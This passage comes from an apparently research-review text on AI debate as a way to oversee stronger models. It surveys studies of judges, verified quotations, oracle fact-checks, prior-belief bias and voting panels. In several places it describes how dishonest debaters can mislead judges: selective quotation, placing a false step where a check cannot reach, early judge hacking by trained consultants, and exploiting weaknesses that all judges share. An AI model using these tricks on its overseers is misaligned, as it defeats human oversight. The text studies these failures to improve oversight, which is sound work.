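The second prediction from the persuasion experiments was that requiring an able judge to examine each claim will make argument quality count for more in the verdict. To test this, researchers could take debates with known answers and vary how strong the honest side's argument is, whether the dishonest side uses a credibility cue, and what the judge does before giving a verdict. Some judges would restate every claim, and others would test every claim in about the same number of words. Repeating the experiment with stronger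 and weaker judges would show how much the judge's ability matters.

Suppose, for illustration, that restating gives a judge the weights a = 0.5 and b = 1 in the earlier formula, and that testing gives it a = 1.5 and b = 0.3. When the honest side has the better argument, a cue on the dishonest side lowers the honest side's win rate from 62% to 38% with the restating judge, but only from 82% to 77% with the testing judge. Finding the same drop with both judges would be evidence against the prediction.

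Researchers would also need proof that the judges had checked the critic's claims. They could plant a false step in an argument that looks sound, give the judge everything it needs to find the error, and see whether the verdict changes. Including some critiques that reach the wrong conclusion would help show whether the judge checks critiques or just repeats them.

No published study seems to have varied both the judge's instructions and the credibility cues while using arguments that differ in quality. Elasky and colleagues changed the instructions but didn't add cues. Tapwal and colleagues changed both the procedure and the cues, but their summaries were equally good, so the judge had no difference in quality to find. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of listener. When OpenAI's o3 had to discover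 what a program knew and valued, it did no better than chance at persuading the program, which responded only to relevant information. But o3 persuaded people better than human persuaders did, most clearly when it knew their views in advance. Rhetoric could explain the contrast, but people and a simple program differ in many ways besides how carefully they examine an argument.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) may be the closest study on the argument side. Its AI judges answer legal questions after reading arguments from advocates of differing quality, and the analysis separates the effect of legal content from that of rhetorical form. The design would come close to testing the prediction if it added a condition in which the same judges must test each legal claim before deciding.

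## Verified quotations and limited fact-checks

A judge can check a program or a puzzle by working through it, as the better judges did in Elasky and colleagues' study. Reasoning won't help much when the answer depends on a document that only the debaters have read. The judge then needs a way to compare their claims with the source, and the simplest is software that checks whether a quotation is genuine. Much of the evidence in favour of debate comes from experiments that used such software.

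### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The main experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one.

The first results were discouraging, because quotations helped judges but arguments did not, at least when judges could look things up themselves. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave human judges written arguments for both answers, with quotations, and then a round of rebuttals by professional writers. The judges could also look through the story and had five minutes for each decision. They chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, against 74.8% when they had the story and quotations but no arguments, a difference that was not significant. An earlier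 experiment with a single round of arguments had also found no benefit from the arguments, but it did find that quotations made judges more accurate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with judges who could not read the story. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could reveal short passages, which the judge saw highlighted as genuine. The judge could question both sides and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04), although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued in place of people. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and it was much worse at defending wrong answers.

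Two studies from 2024 got better results from AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, used GPT-4-Turbo without further training, while Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a much smaller model to win debates. The table shows how often judges were right in each experiment. The questions and judges differed, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

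| Year | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People | People who could look through the story | 72% | Not tested | 75% |
| 2023 | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | A language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| 2024 | Llama 3 8B, trained to debate | GPT-4-Turbo, trained to judge | 77% | 68% | Not tested |

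### When persuasion favours the truth

Khan and colleagues wanted a measure of a debater's skill that didn't require knowing the right answers. They called it persuasiveness and based it on how often the judge picked the debater's side. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters also swapped sides. From the results of a tournament, the researchers gave every debater an Elo rating, as in chess:

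chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time.

The tournament had 20 debaters based on four language models. To make a model more persuasive, the researchers often used best-of-N, in which another model picks the most persuasive of several versions of each argument. They then rated each debater separately on right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The judge was therefore more accurate when copies of a more persuasive model debated each other. Two other AI judges showed the same trend. With consultants, more persuasive models led to less accurate judging, because selecting persuasive arguments helped consultants more with wrong answers than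 with right ones.

This is the strongest evidence that persuasion can favour the truth, and it bears directly on the worry that a model trained to convince will learn to deceive. But the better debaters also used more genuine quotations, and longer ones. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side. Much of the winners' skill was probably in finding the right passage.

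The researchers had also addressed one credibility cue, length, in advance. Their AI judge favoured longer arguments in a separate tournament, so they rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Without these limits, the ratings would have partly measured length.

Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's confidence as a training reward rather than to select among drafts, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶). By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Because the software had confirmed which quotations were genuine, more quoted text usually meant more evidence. Without that check, debaters trained on the same reward could have learned to make quotations up.

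Training consultants against the same judge produced different results. In the final model, 98% of the material quoted in the second speech had already appeared in the first, and the judge was no more accurate than before training. The consultants' win rates with this judge also had a correlation of only 0.51 with their win rates with a different judge, compared with 0.98 for the debaters. This looks like an early stage of judge hacking, which having an opponent seems to have discouraged in the debaters.

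Rebuttals added surprisingly little to the judge's accuracy. When the judge read two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time, almost as often as in debate. One-round debates, which left no room for rebuttal, were as accurate as two-round ones. The judge benefited from seeing evidence for both answers, but showed little sign of benefiting from one debater exposing the other's falsehoods, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had in mind in 2018.

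### The same test without a hidden text

In all the 2023 and 2024 experiments above, the judge started with almost no information, so nearly any honest evidence would help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge and the debaters see the same material. Their nine sets of questions included mathematics, logic and science as well as reading.

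On the reading tasks, where only the debaters had the text, debate beat both consultancy and unaided answering for every judge except the weakest. On the text-only tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate also beat consultancy, but weak judges did about as well answering the question themselves. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

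The link between persuasiveness and truth weakened too. The advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the debaters' ratings only on the reading tasks. The encouraging trend that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on a judge that lacks information and debaters who can supply it in a form the judge can trust. A genuine quotation from a proof won't much help a judge that lacks the skill to follow the proof.

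Even on the reading tasks, every judge did best when it could read the whole text. Khan and colleagues found the same. An AI judge was 92.5% accurate when it had the story and 75.6% accurate when it had only the debate. Developers should probably let the judge read any source that is short enough. Verified quotations are more useful when the relevant material runs to thousands of pages.

### What a genuine quotation leaves open

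The software in these experiments checks whether a quotation exactly matches text in the source. A match shows that the words appear there, but not whether they support the debater's answer.

Parrish and colleagues used a question about a machine that has captured some people aboard an alien ship. The right answer is that the machine's main concern is to deliver them to its masters unharmed. The wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. A writer defending the wrong answer quoted a line in which the machine worries about displeasing its masters, and argued that bounty hunters would also want their captives undamaged. The quoted line is in the story, but the story has no bounty hunters. The other side pointed this out but could not prove it with a quotation, because no quotation can show that something is missing from a text.

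Selective quotation is even harder to detect. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, but has to find it first. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations (a debate could count in both groups). AI judges also sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

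In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For the best models, that figure was between 72% and 78%. An AI judge assessed whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70.

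Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation didn't cover. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week. The quotation recommended the aspirin and the dose but gave no starting date. Less often, a model turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one or applied it to more patients than the guideline did.

Many of the details that the quotations didn't support still matched the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found full support for more claims, which raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. Unlike these models, which had no incentive to mislead, a debater rewarded for winning would have an incentive to put its false step in the part of a claim that the quotation doesn't support.

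### Checkers that open the source

A better check would be to open the cited source and decide whether it supports the claim. Several 2026 studies have tried this with AI checkers, though not inside a debate. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an AI judge compared claims about biomedical research with the titles and abstracts of the papers cited for them. DeepSeek-V4 gave 3,342 citations that led to a real paper, and the judge found that 41% fully supported the claim, 46% partly supported it and 13% didn't support it. Some of the partial cases may have had better support in the full papers, which the judge didn't read.

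The checkers also make mistakes, which tend to favour the writer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and their citations. An AI checker agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and in 85% of the disagreements it had accepted a claim that the researchers had not. One system's confusing claims caused some of the disagreement, but excluding that system raised agreement only to 75%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats any single checker's verdict as uncertain for similar reasons.

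*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that missed errors in legal citations create false reassurance. Its preliminary tests suggest that models may especially struggle to notice when a writer cites the wrong one of two closely connected cases, such as a ruling and a later ruling that criticises it. In a debate, this weakness would matter more than the average error rate, because training rewards debaters for finding the mistakes a checker misses.

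### An oracle for invented worlds

Another problem with a checker that answers only a few questions is that somebody has to choose what to ask. In a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three invented worlds, then produced 106 questions about them. Two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which could both read the descriptions, debated each question three times, with one arguing honestly and the other dishonestly. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters.

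The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but it could ask an oracle about a limited number of the debaters' claims. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
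| 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

A few fact-checks made both judges worse. With two questions, the 70B judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to 30 out of 318, far more than chance would explain. The 8B judge's increase is less certain, especially with one question.

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without asking questions but incorrectly after asking some, and found two main causes. The first was a misleading answer from the oracle, which accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made an honest debater look like a liar.

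The second cause accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes. The judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then took the oracle's confirmation as a reason to believe the whole argument. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. If the oracle confirms that the rival kept control of some mountain passes, the judge learns almost nothing about the two economies.

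A calculation with invented figures shows how little a confirmation should count. Suppose an honest debater's claims are true 95% of the time and a dishonest debater's 70% of the time. The judge thinks a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and asks an oracle to check one of the debater's claims, picked at random. A "yes" should raise the judge's confidence that the debater is honest only from 50% to 58%, because dishonest debaters also make many true claims. A "no" should lower it to about 14%, or only to 28% if the oracle wrongly rejects one true claim in ten. A judge that treats "yes" as strong evidence and "no" as proof will make both of the mistakes the researcher found.

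The experiment was poorly suited to showing a benefit from fact-checks. Without the oracle, the 70B judge got only 6 debates wrong, so the oracle's answers could correct at most 6 verdicts but could turn as many as 312 correct ones wrong. Nobody had trained the dishonest debaters to win, and more skilled ones would have caused more wrong verdicts for the oracle to correct.

The dishonest debater lost all 39 debates with 20 questions, which suggests that enough checking repairs the damage, but the sample is small. If the debater's true win rate were still 5.3%, as with five questions, it would lose all 39 about one time in eight.

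### Records with gaps

A partial check can do harm even when everything in it is true. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI judges to spot answers that cited out-of-date internet standards. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old document and its replacement. The researchers removed any direct mention of the replacement from the abstracts. Some judges also got an entry from an official-looking record of replacements. For 24 outdated documents, the researchers deleted the replacement from that record. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

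| Judge | Documents only | Record lists the old document as in force | Record lists no replacement | In force, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The judges missed errors that they could find without help, and usually raised no objection. The third column is the most worrying for debate, because "no replacement recorded" was a true statement about the record. When Shah and colleagues gave the judges a way to report that the record and the documents disagreed, Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, so it had often detected the conflict and still followed the record. The other judges rarely or never reported a disagreement.

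Trusting an official record is reasonable, and the judges were almost perfect when the record was complete. The warning worked for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 raised none of these false alarms with the unqualified record, but 8 in 48 cases with the warning, the same number as with no record. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, when they needed to weigh it against the documents.

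### What a check has to cover

The fourth prediction from the persuasion experiments was that verifying sources would help only if it covered the claims that decide the question. The oracle's confirmations of irrelevant claims fit this well, as do the successful debates about stories, where a few passages often settled the question and both sides could look for them. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly by giving judges the same debates with a decisive claim confirmed, an irrelevant claim confirmed, or neither.

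The prediction was also incomplete. The question about the penalty failed because the oracle's answer was wrong, and the one about internet standards failed because judges treated a gap in the record as evidence that nothing had changed. A useful check has to be accurate and to distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. Showing the judge the relevant passage with some surrounding text would help with both, since a judge who read the line about the penalty could have seen that it didn't mention a dispute.

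A check should be labeled with only what it established, for instance "these words appear in the story" instead of "verified". A quotation can also be accurate and complete but come from a bad source. Zhang and colleagues note that a claim fully supported by a guideline can still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

It also matters who chooses the claims to check. The 8B judge often chose badly. This is unsurprising, because a judge that could identify the decisive claims would already understand much of the debate. An opponent who has read the source is better placed to choose, and has a strong incentive to pick the weakest point. In the debates about stories, the debaters chose the passages and the judge only had to read them.

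Checking everything would avoid the need to choose what to check, but it is becoming more work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and found that newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, including more obscure cases that take longer to verify. Even unlimited checking would leave some questions open. In 14% of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the right answer depended on a large inference or a guess that went beyond the text.

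## Judges' prior beliefs and panels of judges

When the evidence in a debate doesn't settle the question, the judge still has its prior beliefs, and a debater who argues for them has an advantage. Agreement with the judge then works like a credibility cue, because it makes an argument more convincing without improving its reasons. It differs from a citation or a confident tone in two ways. Usually only one side has it, so it can't cancel out as cues might when both debaters use them. It may also be good evidence. For example, an engineer who hears a fluent case for a perpetual-motion machine is right to doubt it from the start.

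### Counting a belief twice

Probability theory gives prior beliefs a proper role:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the evidence

Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The honest debater then presents evidence that is three times as likely to exist if the answer is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a 43% chance, so the judge still picks the wrong answer despite reasoning correctly. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance to 69%.

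The judge makes a mistake if the belief also affects how good the evidence looks. If each piece seems only 1.5 times as likely, the chance is 27% after the first and 36% after the second. This judge has counted the belief twice, as a starting point and again in assessing the argument. Petty and Cacioppo's biased elaboration works in a similar way.

AI judges seem to favour arguments that match their prior beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rate 27,756 persuasive arguments on matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation. They told the models to judge only the rhetoric, which should have made the models' own beliefs irrelevant. Even so, a bare assertion that matched a model's trained beliefs scored higher than a well-made argument against them. Inflated ratings of this kind made up 88% of the failures they analysed, and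 the same bias appeared when models graded essays and judged debates.

A debate judge has to decide who is right, not who argued better, so its prior beliefs are relevant. On most factual questions, a model's trained beliefs are probably correct. But on questions the judge can't answer reliably, rewarding agreement with its beliefs will teach the proposer to repeat the judge's mistakes.

### Can debate correct a false belief?

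Carro and colleagues tested this on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and planets around other stars. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger travel in the 1970s. The true statement in that pair is that the United States banned such flights.

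Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements. The judges were 507 people, about half of whom started with the false general belief. Each judged one debate or consultancy, and the table shows how many chose the true specific statement before and after it.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a final question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
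| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = .028), which implies that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 after it. But the group started below chance, so some of the improvement could have come from people guessing again. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher than in consultancy, but a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −6 to +24.

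Three groups answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Their combined accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Debate seems to have helped people, though about two in five still answered incorrectly afterwards.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit extends to related questions. After a debate about 1970s policy, for instance, they might ask judges about a supersonic aircraft's accident in 2000. Judges got 58.4% of these questions right, but the 95% interval (49% to 67%) includes chance.

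Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in these debates. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. One belief labelled true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". Whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ, so a judge with the "false" belief may have been well informed.

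### AI judges with their own beliefs and assigned ones

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Some judges used their own knowledge, while others were instructed to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for five commercial models.

| Judge | With its own beliefs | With assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
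| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |

The gains for GPT-5.2 with its own beliefs, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs, are significant, but the other changes are not. Three small open models did worse after debate when they used their own beliefs, and the drop was significant for one, a Gemma model whose accuracy fell from 72% to 48%.

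The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is therefore too strong. GPT-5.2 got rid of about a third of its errors. Most of the commercial models already answered most questions correctly, so they had much less room to improve than people who were close to guessing.

Claude Sonnet 4's results as a judge with assigned beliefs show how debate can entrench a belief. After a debate, accuracy rose slightly, from 91% to 93%, among judges assigned the true belief, but fell from 13% to 8% among those assigned the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% for those with the false one. A debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes, which a judge looking for support can use. A consultant argues for only one answer, which contradicts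 the judge's belief half the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as debate raised its accuracy from 4% to 20% when it was assigned the false belief. An assigned belief is also a poor substitute for a real one. Judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its answer may just have been playing its role.

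### Sceptics and believers on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had scientific sources to cite. The judges could ask questions.

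Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. The paper's summary reports a 15.2-point improvement from debate for judges with mainstream views, but that figure is the gap between debate and consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making those judges less accurate. They abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

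The consultancy results also give a rough measure of how informative agreement is. The next table shows how often the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant.

| Consultant's position | Judge already agreed | Judge disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong | 81% | 51% |

Consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer did better than those who disagreed, by 15 points when the consultant was right and 30 points when the consultant was wrong. Some of this gap is reasonable, since the judges' first answers were right about 61% of the time. But wrong consultants who agreed with the judge did about as well as right ones who disagreed, which would be a bad property in a training signal.

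The study tests strong beliefs less well than its subject suggests. Before any debate, sceptics were right almost as often as people with mainstream views (about 61% against 64%), so a person's general attitude to the pandemic did little to predict their answers to these claims. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

Their AI judges did best when they had a human profile. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time with no profile, and 78.5% of the time when both it and the debaters had a participant's demographic details and views on COVID-19. It is unclear why this helped. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, assigned beliefs lowered accuracy to about 50%, most likely because those beliefs were false and almost dictated the wrong answer, whereas someone's opinion of vaccines does little to determine their answer about cloth masks.

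### Believing that the model is usually right

A supervisor with no opinion on a question may still have a firm opinion of the model answering it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to check.

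GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After doing their research, the people were right on 74% without the list of suggested checks and 73% with it, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. Experts thought only 39% of the checks were likely to help a non-expert find GPT-4's mistakes.

Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Several people explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support, which is sound only if a contradiction would have been easy to find. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but over many wrong answers their confidence, measured in log-odds, should fall on average, whereas here it rose. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, though, and these may have been unusually hard to check. Research was still of some use,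 because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people working alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who got the answer right exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot (4.5 on average, against 5.6). The researchers suspect that people answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. Hard questions may also have needed more messages, so this difference doesn't prove that they did. People who deferred would score higher as models improved, but they would still catch none of the models' errors.

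Debate might protect against this if the judge doesn't know which answer the model prefers. Two debaters defending rival answers can keep that hidden, but in a critique protocol the judge knows the proposer's view from the start. In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave some people a short argument for each answer while they consulted GPT-3.5, which is a much more limited exchange than a full debate. These people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only consulted the model and 75% for the model by itself.

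### What a vote can remove

If one judge's beliefs are unreliable, a natural remedy is to ask several. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. If judges have different blind spots, the others will outvote a judge who is fooled by a trick. They also warn that adding members to a jury will not remove a bias that all its members share.

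The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, many people voting together can, in suitable circumstances, decide better than a few or one. The basic theorem needs judges who are right more often than not and who make their errors independently. If three such judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

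3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.7 this is 78%. For p = 0.4 it is 35%, so voting makes poor judges worse.

The next table compares two invented panels in which each judge is right 70% of the time. In the first, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, one trick fools every judge on 20% of questions, and on the rest each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | One shared weakness |
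|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 7 | 87% | 80% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

With three judges, the panels look almost the same, so a small trial might not reveal the shared weakness. Adding more judges removes the independent errors, but it can never raise the second panel above 80%.

Real AI judges share many errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), five small models judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Letting judges debate each other made them less accurate than the strongest judge in the group. Using different model families may not be enough to prevent shared errors, as Zhou's mixed panel showed.

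Panels that average scores are also vulnerable to a single judge's error. If two judges give a bad answer 3 out of 10 and a third, fooled by a trick, gives it 10, the average is 5.3 but the median is still 3. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that one judge with a systematic fault can bias a plain average, whatever the size of the panel. They replace the average with a more robust estimate, which they report tolerates faults in up to half the panel. It can't help when most of the judges fall for the same trick.

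### Voting and discussion in practice

Carro and colleagues report that voting improved human judges' accuracy more than any other panel method. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with simple voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

But these figures compare panels before the debate with panels after it, so most of the gain comes from the debate. It is fairer to compare the panels with the individual judges whose verdicts the researchers regrouped to form them. Those judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so simple voting added about 1 point and weighted voting about 4. The jury formula predicts 67% for three independent judges with that accuracy, and with only about 72 panels, the results are compatible with that prediction. Weighted voting got only two more panels right than simple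 voting.

UK AISI lists as an open question whether confidence weighting should discount a person's less confident choices or people whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Confidence weighting worked here because confident people were more often right, but it would do harm in a debate that makes mistaken judges confident. If two judges are right with a confidence of 45 each and a third is wrong with a confidence of 95, the third judge outweighs their combined 90 and the panel gives the wrong answer.

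Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. When people discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

No panel method significantly improved the AI judges' overall accuracy, partly because of how the panels were designed. The researchers built panels of three or seven judges and gave the majority the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the other half. If the judges keep their beliefs, a vote will be right about 50% of the time whatever the panel's size. With simple voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, much as the calculation for shared errors would suggest.

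Forcing these copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Accuracy fell mostly in panels where the majority had started with the true belief. More than half of the judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with about 5% of those in the majority.

When panels did not have to reach consensus, outnumbered judges changed their answers more often if they held the true belief than if they held the false one. In panels of three identical models, 25.8% of outnumbered judges with the true belief dropped the right answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. This counts against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the difference could have been chance once the analysis allowed for the judges' confidence (p = .22). The judges with the false belief may also have been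 following their role more stubbornly, rather than finding the false arguments better.

Panels that mixed models reversed the pattern. In mixed panels of seven, 27.8% of outnumbered judges with the false belief switched to the right answer, while only 11.1% of those with the true belief abandoned it. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), but half of that gain only recovered accuracy lost during the debate, before which they had scored 61.3%. The mixed judges also had different demographic profiles, so it is unclear whether the models or the profiles caused the reversal.

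These results only partly test the case for diverse juries. Carro and colleagues didn't try voting in mixed panels, the combination the argument best supports, and their debaters hadn't been trained to beat the judges. Training could undo much of a panel's advantage, because a debater gains most from errors shared by a majority of the panel. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving points out that judges may rarely be wrong on ordinary questions and still be wrong on most of the questions trained debaters steer them towards. In the invented panel above, the shared weakness affects 20% of questions. If training raised that to 60%, even a very large panel would be right only 40% of the time.

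## Protocols that ask the judge about one small claim

Every judge on a panel still has to assess the whole argument. Theorists have tried asking the judge to rule on only one small claim. In this method, called recursive debate, the debaters split a long argument into parts, pick a part they disagree about and split that again, until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

### From a program to a version number

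Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. The proposer says that the change works, and the dispute narrows step by step:

1. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The proposer traces the function on that input and gets the right value.
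3. The critic disputes one step of the trace, where the function calls a library (a collection of ready-made code), and says the library behaves differently.
4. The proposer cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge can now look up the version number and decide who is right about it, without reading the program.

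This can greatly reduce the judge's work. If every claim splits into ten and the debaters go down four levels, the full argument ends in 10,000 small claims, and the judge rules on only one of them. But the critic has to know which branch to follow at each level.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a simpler protocol without levels. The proposer writes out every step of the argument, the critic points to one that is wrong, and the judge rules on that step. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, the disputed step might be whether one trial has a clear methodological flaw. This works if the proposer can write down the whole argument. For the program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, whereas recursive debate expands only the parts in dispute.

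### Less to follow and fewer cues

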